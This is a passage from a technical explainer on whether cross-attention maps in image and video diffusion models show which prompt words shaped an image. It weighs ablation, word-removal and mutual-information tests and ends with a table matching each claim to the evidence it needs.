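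Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. For a hostile film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and scored the review 0.01, or negative. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. A heatmap of either set would look like an explanation, but "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the score.

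Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to consider the whole model. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted after training are not ones the network would have produced. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) also notes that changing the weights without retraining can bias the result.

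Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights to see whether the task needs attention at all. The second retrains the model from several random seeds to see how much attention varies without deliberate changes. The third freezes a trained model's attention weights and uses them in a diagnostic model. The fourth trains a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention. They found alternative weights that reliably gave the same predictions, but those weights did poorly in the diagnostic model, so the learned weights contained useful information that the alternatives lacked. They concluded only that earlier experiments had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.

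*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that there is little reason to prefer attention for finding which inputs mattered most, because saliency methods such as gradients and leave-one-out exist for that purpose. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises great care in drawing conclusions from attention, but says it can still help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input.

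### Which arguments apply to generators

The last column of the table is the most relevant to image generators. Attention agreed fairly well with importance when each word's vector contained only that word, but less well when the encoder mixed in context. CLIP and T5 both mix context into the vectors, and a generator's self-attention then moves the content around the latent, so its attention weights could diverge from importance at least as much.

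The argument that attention weights are poor explanations because different weights can produce the same output is weaker for generators. A text classifier reduces a whole review to one number, which many sets of weights can produce. A generated image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and Prompt-to-Prompt showed that replacing the weights can change its layout.

Within a single head of Wan's smaller model, the 512 attention weights at a position determine an output of only 128 numbers, so infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. With a short prompt, however, most of the 512 tokens are padding. Much of this freedom probably consists of moving weight between padding tokens, whose maps nobody looks at.

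A generator's output can also change while its attention weights stay the same. Bae and colleagues edited the value and output matrices of Stable Diffusion, which changed what a layer contributed without changing the formula for its attention weights.

The equal-weights test is easy to adapt to a generator. It would give "cat" its average weight at every position and rescale the other tokens' weights so that each row still sums to 1. In the earlier example with two positions, "cat" had weights of 0.15 and 0.05, so both become 0.10. At position 1, the start token's weight rises from 0.80 to about 0.85 and that of "ball" from 0.05 to about 0.053. If the cat still appears in the same place in the image, the pattern in the map for "cat" did not determine the cat's position.

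The objection about retraining applies to this test too, because the network was never trained with a flattened map. Flattening another word's map provides a control. Deleting a word from the prompt mostly avoids the problem, since "a cat on a rug" is as ordinary a prompt as "a black cat on a rug".

### Removing a word and mapping the change

Anyone who can fix the seed can test a map in five steps:

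1. Generate an image and save the word's attention map. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, fix that noise too.
2. Remove or replace the word, and generate again with the same seed and settings.
3. Measure how much the image has changed at each position.
4. Calculate the correlation between the change and the attention map.
5. Repeat with a control word and with several seeds.

For step 3, let I be the original image and I′ the new one. The change at position (x, y) is

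$$C(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(I_c(x,y)-I'_c(x,y)\right)^2}$$

where c runs over the red, green and blue channels. The image should first be reduced to the map's resolution, or the comparison will include detail that the map cannot contain.

The control matters because some parts of a picture change after almost any edit. The invented numbers below are for "a ball rolling slowly across a floor", with "slowly" as the control.

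| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Correlation with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map for "ball" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Change after removing "ball" | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Change after removing "slowly" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Difference between the changes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The map for "ball" predicts the effect of removing "slowly" even better than the effect of removing "ball", so the correlation of 0.95 is not strong support for the map. The correlation disappears when the control is subtracted, because position 4 is easy to disturb whichever word is removed.

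Removing a word and replacing it measure slightly different things. Removal shifts every later word to an earlier position, which can matter in a model like FLUX.1, where many heads attend to text position 7. A replacement with the same number of tokens keeps the later words in place, but the new word adds its own content. Replacing "cat" with "dog" may leave four legs and a tail where they were, so the change in the image understates what "cat" contributed.

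A map can be bright in a region where the word's expected effect is missing. In an example from Structured Diffusion, a method for attaching attributes to the right objects, the map for "yellow" marks floor tiles that do not turn yellow. The word could still have affected the tiles' brightness or pattern. Replacing "yellow" with "blue" and keeping the same seed would show whether the tiles depend on the word at all.

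A large change where the map is dim suggests that the word affected the image by another route, such as the vectors of later words or self-attention. To isolate the effect of the word's own attention weights, a researcher has to keep the text vectors fixed and change only the weights, as in the flattening test.

### When a small edit changes the whole picture

Each step of generation starts from the result of the last, so a slight difference at the first step can grow into a different picture. Removing "ball" from the prompt may move the furniture. A map of the change then covers the whole frame, even if the word directly affected only a small part of it.

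In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed words in the captions of photographs and regenerated the pictures. The correlation between the change in the image and the attention map was 0.77 in one example where the change stayed local, and −0.21 in another where one word altered the whole image. The negative correlation alone doesn't show that the map was wrong about where the word first acted.

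One remedy is to hold the layout fixed. Prompt-to-Prompt copies the attention weights from the original run, which keeps most objects in place. This makes the test partly circular, because the new word's value vector enters each position in proportion to the copied weight, so the image tends to change where the map is bright. Copying self-attention maps from the middle layers also preserves much of the layout, and it is a fairer test because it leaves cross-attention free to change. Removing the word partway through the run keeps the layout too, but measures only the word's influence from that step on.

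A cleaner remedy is to compare noise predictions at the same latent. The network estimates the noise in one noisy latent twice, with and without the word in the prompt. Only the prompt changes, so any difference between the estimates comes from the word, not from differences that built up over earlier steps. Kong and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure of information.

### Conditional mutual information

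Their method starts from a mathematical link between removing noise and assigning probabilities. Take an image x, add random noise ε, and call the result x_α. The number α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a low α means a very noisy image. Let c be the prompt without the word of interest, and let ε̂ be the network's estimate of the noise. For a perfect denoiser,

$$-\log p(x\mid c)=\tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)\rVert^2\,d\alpha+\text{constant}$$

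𝔼 averages over random noise, and the integral sums over all noise levels. An image is therefore more probable under a prompt if the prompt helps the network predict the noise added to the image.

Subtracting the equation without the word y from the same equation with y included shows how much the word raises the image's probability. This is the pointwise conditional mutual information between the word and the image, given the rest of the prompt. "Pointwise" means it concerns one image and one prompt, whereas mutual information is normally an average over many.

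The squared error is a sum over positions, so the information can be divided among them too. Kong and colleagues mainly use a version built from the difference between the two estimates. At position j it is

$$i_j(x;y\mid c)=\tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y,c)\right)_j^2\right]d\alpha$$

If the word makes no difference to the estimate at j, the value is 0. The actual noise no longer appears in the formula, which needs justification. Suppose the network's estimate at some position and noise level is 0.4 without the word and 0.8 with it. Suppose also that, given everything the network receives, the actual noise was equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.4, so the best estimate with the word is their average, 0.8.

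| Actual noise | Squared error without the word | Squared error with the word | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The average reduction in error is 0.16, the same as the squared difference between the estimates, (0.8 − 0.4)². The two averages are equal for any perfect denoiser, because the error that remains after the best possible estimate is unrelated to anything the network could have calculated from its input. The squared difference is better for heatmaps because it is never negative and varies less from one noise sample to the next. The reduction in error can be negative when a word makes the image less likely.

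Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model in these experiments, is not a perfect denoiser. Its two estimates can be wrong by different amounts, so the result may be higher or lower than the true information. The calculation also takes place in the latent, and the heatmap is enlarged for display, as attention maps are.

The method needs no attention weights, so it avoids the storage problem and works with any network design. Kong and colleagues suggest that it could suit models available only through an online interface. However, the interface would have to return noise estimates for latents that the user supplies, so the method would not work with a service that returns only finished pictures.

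### A word can matter alone and add nothing in context

The result depends on the other words in the prompt. In a caption that included "turboprop", the word "airplane" had almost no conditional information, and its heatmap failed to highlight the plane. When Kong and colleagues left out the context and calculated the mutual information between "airplane" and the image, the heatmap highlighted the plane.

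The plain mutual information heatmap compares a prompt containing only the word with an empty prompt, while the conditional heatmap compares the whole prompt with the same prompt minus the word. A high plain value with a low conditional value suggests that the word is relevant but redundant.

For nouns, the two values were strongly correlated across images (0.89). For abstract words, such as verbs, adverbs and prepositions, the correlation was only 0.17, and most of the conditional values were close to zero. The rest of a caption often makes these words unnecessary, so a faint or scattered map for an adverb could also mean that the word adds little information.

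Redundancy can also make a removal test misleading. If a prompt mentions "a fire engine" and "red", either may be enough to make the engine red. Removing only "red" would then change nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the word had no influence. Removing both would show that the colour depended on at least one of them. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate a word's unique contribution from what it shares with other words.

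The information measure can also test word order, which a word's attention map does not show. Kong and colleagues gave the model photographs, each with a correct caption and a caption with the two objects swapped, and chose the caption with more information about the image. The chosen caption was correct for 69.1% of relations, where guessing would give 50%. It was correct for 84.1% of captions with "wearing", but for only 51.2% with "to the left of" and 49.3% with "to the right of". The model may have learned that a person wearing a hat is more plausible than the reverse, without learning to tell left from right.

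### Attention is better at finding objects

Kong and colleagues compared how well the heatmaps locate objects in COCO photographs. They kept only objects mentioned in a caption, which left 6,927 combinations of image, caption and object in 79 categories. For each method they tried many thresholds and reported the best result, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

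| Method | 1 step | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of the whole image | 14.94 | 14.94 | 14.94 |
| DAAM | 37.89 | 34.52 | 35.35 |
| Conditional mutual information | 21.73 | 32.31 | 33.63 |
| DAAM, with noise added as for the information measure | 37.96 | 42.46 | 42.84 |

Attention maps located objects slightly better than conditional information maps did. The information maps tended to highlight distinctive details, such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, and leave the rest of the animal dim. Details outside the object can also be informative, such as the vapor trail behind an airplane.

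The combination in the last row runs DAAM on copies of the photograph with independently added noise, rather than adding the two heatmaps together. Using these copies instead of following one latent through consecutive steps improved the score by about 8 points at 50 and 200 steps.

DAAM also scored higher with one step than with 50 or 200, although at that step the photograph had almost no visible noise and the model had almost nothing left to generate.

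### Which measure predicts the effect of an edit

The most important experiment tests whether either heatmap predicts how the image changes when a word in its caption changes. For each of 100 photographs from ten categories, Kong and colleagues ran the diffusion process backwards to find the starting noise that would reproduce the photograph from its caption, then ran it forwards with one word missing. They also tried swaps such as "bear" for "elephant" and "zebra" for "horse". When the caption was unchanged, their deterministic 100-step sampler almost always recovered the original photograph closely.

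In a photograph of a woman lying in a hospital bed, the attention map for "bed" highlights the bed, but deleting the word barely changes the picture because the model is likely to generate a bed in that setting anyway. The word's low conditional information correctly predicts this result.

The researchers correlated each heatmap with the size of the change after removing a word. At the image level, each photograph contributed one total for the heatmap and one for the change. At the pixel level, they compared the two within each photograph and averaged the results.

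| Correlation with the change | Conditional mutual information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Between images | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Between pixels of an image | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In Kong and colleagues' results, information predicted the changes caused by an edit better than attention did, but neither predicted them well. Squaring the correlations between images shows that information accounts for about 12% of the variation in the size of the change and attention for about 6%. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that information reflects the effect of an edit and attention does not.

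The difference between 0.34 and 0.24 is also less certain than it looks. Kong and colleagues report margins of about 0.01, but a correlation across 100 different images would normally have a sampling error of about 0.09. A larger set of photographs could narrow or reverse the gap.

The information measure also has an advantage because it compares noise estimates with and without the word that the experiment then removes. That design suits the question, but it also makes the result partly expected. The comparison left out an intermediate option, attention weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors, which would show how much of attention's weakness comes from ignoring the values.

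Kong and colleagues generally found that removing a word changed the picture little when the word's conditional information was low. When it was high, removing the word could change the expected area or the whole picture. A low value is therefore a good reason to doubt that a bright attention map shows influence, but a high value does not guarantee that the word's influence is confined to the area the heatmap highlights.

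### From words to heads

The same reasoning applies to claims about individual heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) record cross-attention in Stable Diffusion throughout denoising and make a map for each token. They then remove one word at a time from the prompt and regenerate the image with the same seed. A "spike score" measures how far each head's distribution of token contributions after the removal diverges from the one before.

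They applied this method to prompts with several objects and to difficult descriptions of relations. They report systematic patterns in where tokens act, how meaning drifts after a word is removed, and which heads specialise at different steps. The design improves on reading a single map because the second run shows what happens without the word.

A high spike score shows that a head responded to the removal, but it doesn't show that the head caused the change in the picture. After the first step, the latent differs between the two runs, so a head can spike at step 20 only because the cat is already gone and the head's queries are now computed from a latent that shows an empty rug.

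Removing a word also changes the attention weights of the remaining tokens, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose a head gives "red" a weight of 0.5, "ball" 0.3 and the other tokens 0.2 in total. Removing "red" without changing the remaining scores raises "ball" to 0.6 and the others to 0.4. Both weights double, but their ratio is still 3 to 2. A metric for changes in attention has to account for this, for example by rescaling the remaining tokens' weights to sum to 1 in both runs before comparing them.

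Testing whether an attention head matters requires changing its output and generating the image again. Ablation sets the output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, because the later layers may never have received an output of zero. Several heads can also perform the same function, so removing one may have no effect until the others are removed too.

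Attention and ablation can rank heads very differently by importance. In the study of Qwen-Image's template tokens described earlier, switching off the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did far less harm than switching off the same number of random heads. The heads with the most attention to the prompt were therefore not the most important ones, at least for the last 80% of the steps.

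*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* scores each cross-attention head by its importance to a visual concept. The scores support a causal claim if turning down the high-scoring heads removes the concept sooner than turning down the low-scoring ones. The same comparison would be a good test of any set of heads chosen because their maps look clean.

Some attributes of an image can't be tested by removing a word from the prompt, because no word specifies them. For example, "a portrait of a doctor" leaves the doctor's age and gender open. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find the layers where such attributes are easiest to tell apart, which were mainly self-attention layers. Steering a few of these layers reduced bias in the images more effectively than existing methods did, with fewer visual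 flaws. This supports the view that self-attention plays a large part in determining these attributes. A cross-attention map for "doctor" would therefore be the wrong place to look for the source of the bias, even if it outlined the doctor accurately.

### A comparison with speech recognition

Speech researchers have measured the explanatory power of cross-attention in more detail than image-generation researchers have. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), Papi, Fucci and colleagues studied models that transcribe or translate English and Italian speech. In these models, an encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder attends to those vectors as it generates each token.

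The reference was a saliency method that hides random parts of the audio 20,000 times and records how much the predicted token changes each time. In the English transcription model, the correlation between these saliency maps and attention ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 for single heads. Averaging the heads in the last layer gave 0.59, higher than any single head, and averaging all heads across all layers gave 0.58. For larger models and other language pairs, averaging across all layers gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.63.

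The encoder accounts for part of the disagreement. When the researchers hid the encoder's vectors instead of the audio, the correlation for the English model rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Attention weights apply to those vectors, which already mix sounds from different moments, so the weights match the vectors better than they match the original audio. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention is less informative after an encoder has mixed the words.

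The "half" in the title comes from reading these correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 as 49–63% of the relevance of the input. The share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, not the correlation itself, so the share here is 24–40%. For the encoder's vectors, the reported 52–75% becomes about 27–56%.

Papi and colleagues also tested the maps by deleting the audio that each map ranked highest, 5% at a time, and recording the transcription errors. A better map makes errors rise sooner and gets a higher score. Attention scored 41.2 and the full saliency maps scored 91.3, but the full maps ranked single frequencies within each moment, while attention ranked only whole moments. At the same coarse resolution as attention, the saliency maps scored 52.9. This is the fair comparison, and it shows that most of the original gap came from resolution.

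Attention was much faster to compute than saliency. Running the English model over the test set took about two and a half minutes, while the saliency maps took about 27 hours. It makes sense to use attention to find interesting results quickly and then test the few that matter.

The deletion test would work on image generators, although the percentages don't apply to these models, which produce the whole output together over many steps. A researcher could remove a prompt's words one at a time, starting with the word that received the most attention, and measure how quickly the picture departs from the original. If the picture changes no faster than when the words are removed in random order, the words' attention ranking doesn't match their influence.

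### The evidence each claim needs

Different claims about the same map need different evidence. The examples in the table use a map for "cat" unless another word is given. Each test that generates a new image uses the same seed and settings as the original image, and is repeated with several seeds.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The cat is in this region. | The mask overlaps a hand-drawn outline of the cat more than the masks for other words do. |
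| "Cat" has more attention weight here than elsewhere. | The raw weights, on a shared scale, with the special tokens' share. |
| The word "cat" produced this region. | Removing or replacing "cat" changes the region more than a control edit does, and the two noise predictions at the same latent differ there. |
| The word "cat" had no influence here. | Removing "cat" changes nothing here, and neither does removing it together with other words that imply a cat. |
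| The pattern of the map determined where the cat appears. | Flattening or moving the weights of "cat", with the text vectors unchanged, moves or removes the cat. |
| This head produced the cat. | Switching off the head removes the cat more often than switching off a random head from the same layer. |
| The word "cat" mattered at this step. | Removing "cat" from this step onwards changes the cat more than removing it from the next step onwards. |
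| The model attached "black" to the cat. | Replacing "black" with "white" changes the cat's colour and leaves the other objects' colours alone. |
| "To the left of" put the cat on the left. | Replacing it with "to the right of" makes the cat and the other object trade places. |
| "Running" made the cat in a video move. | Replacing "running" with "sitting" stops the cat, while the camera and the other objects move as before. |
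| The map shows why the model made this image and no other. | No test of a single map is enough. The claim needs separate interventions on the prompt, the seed, the text encoder and the self-attention layers, and evidence about the training data. |
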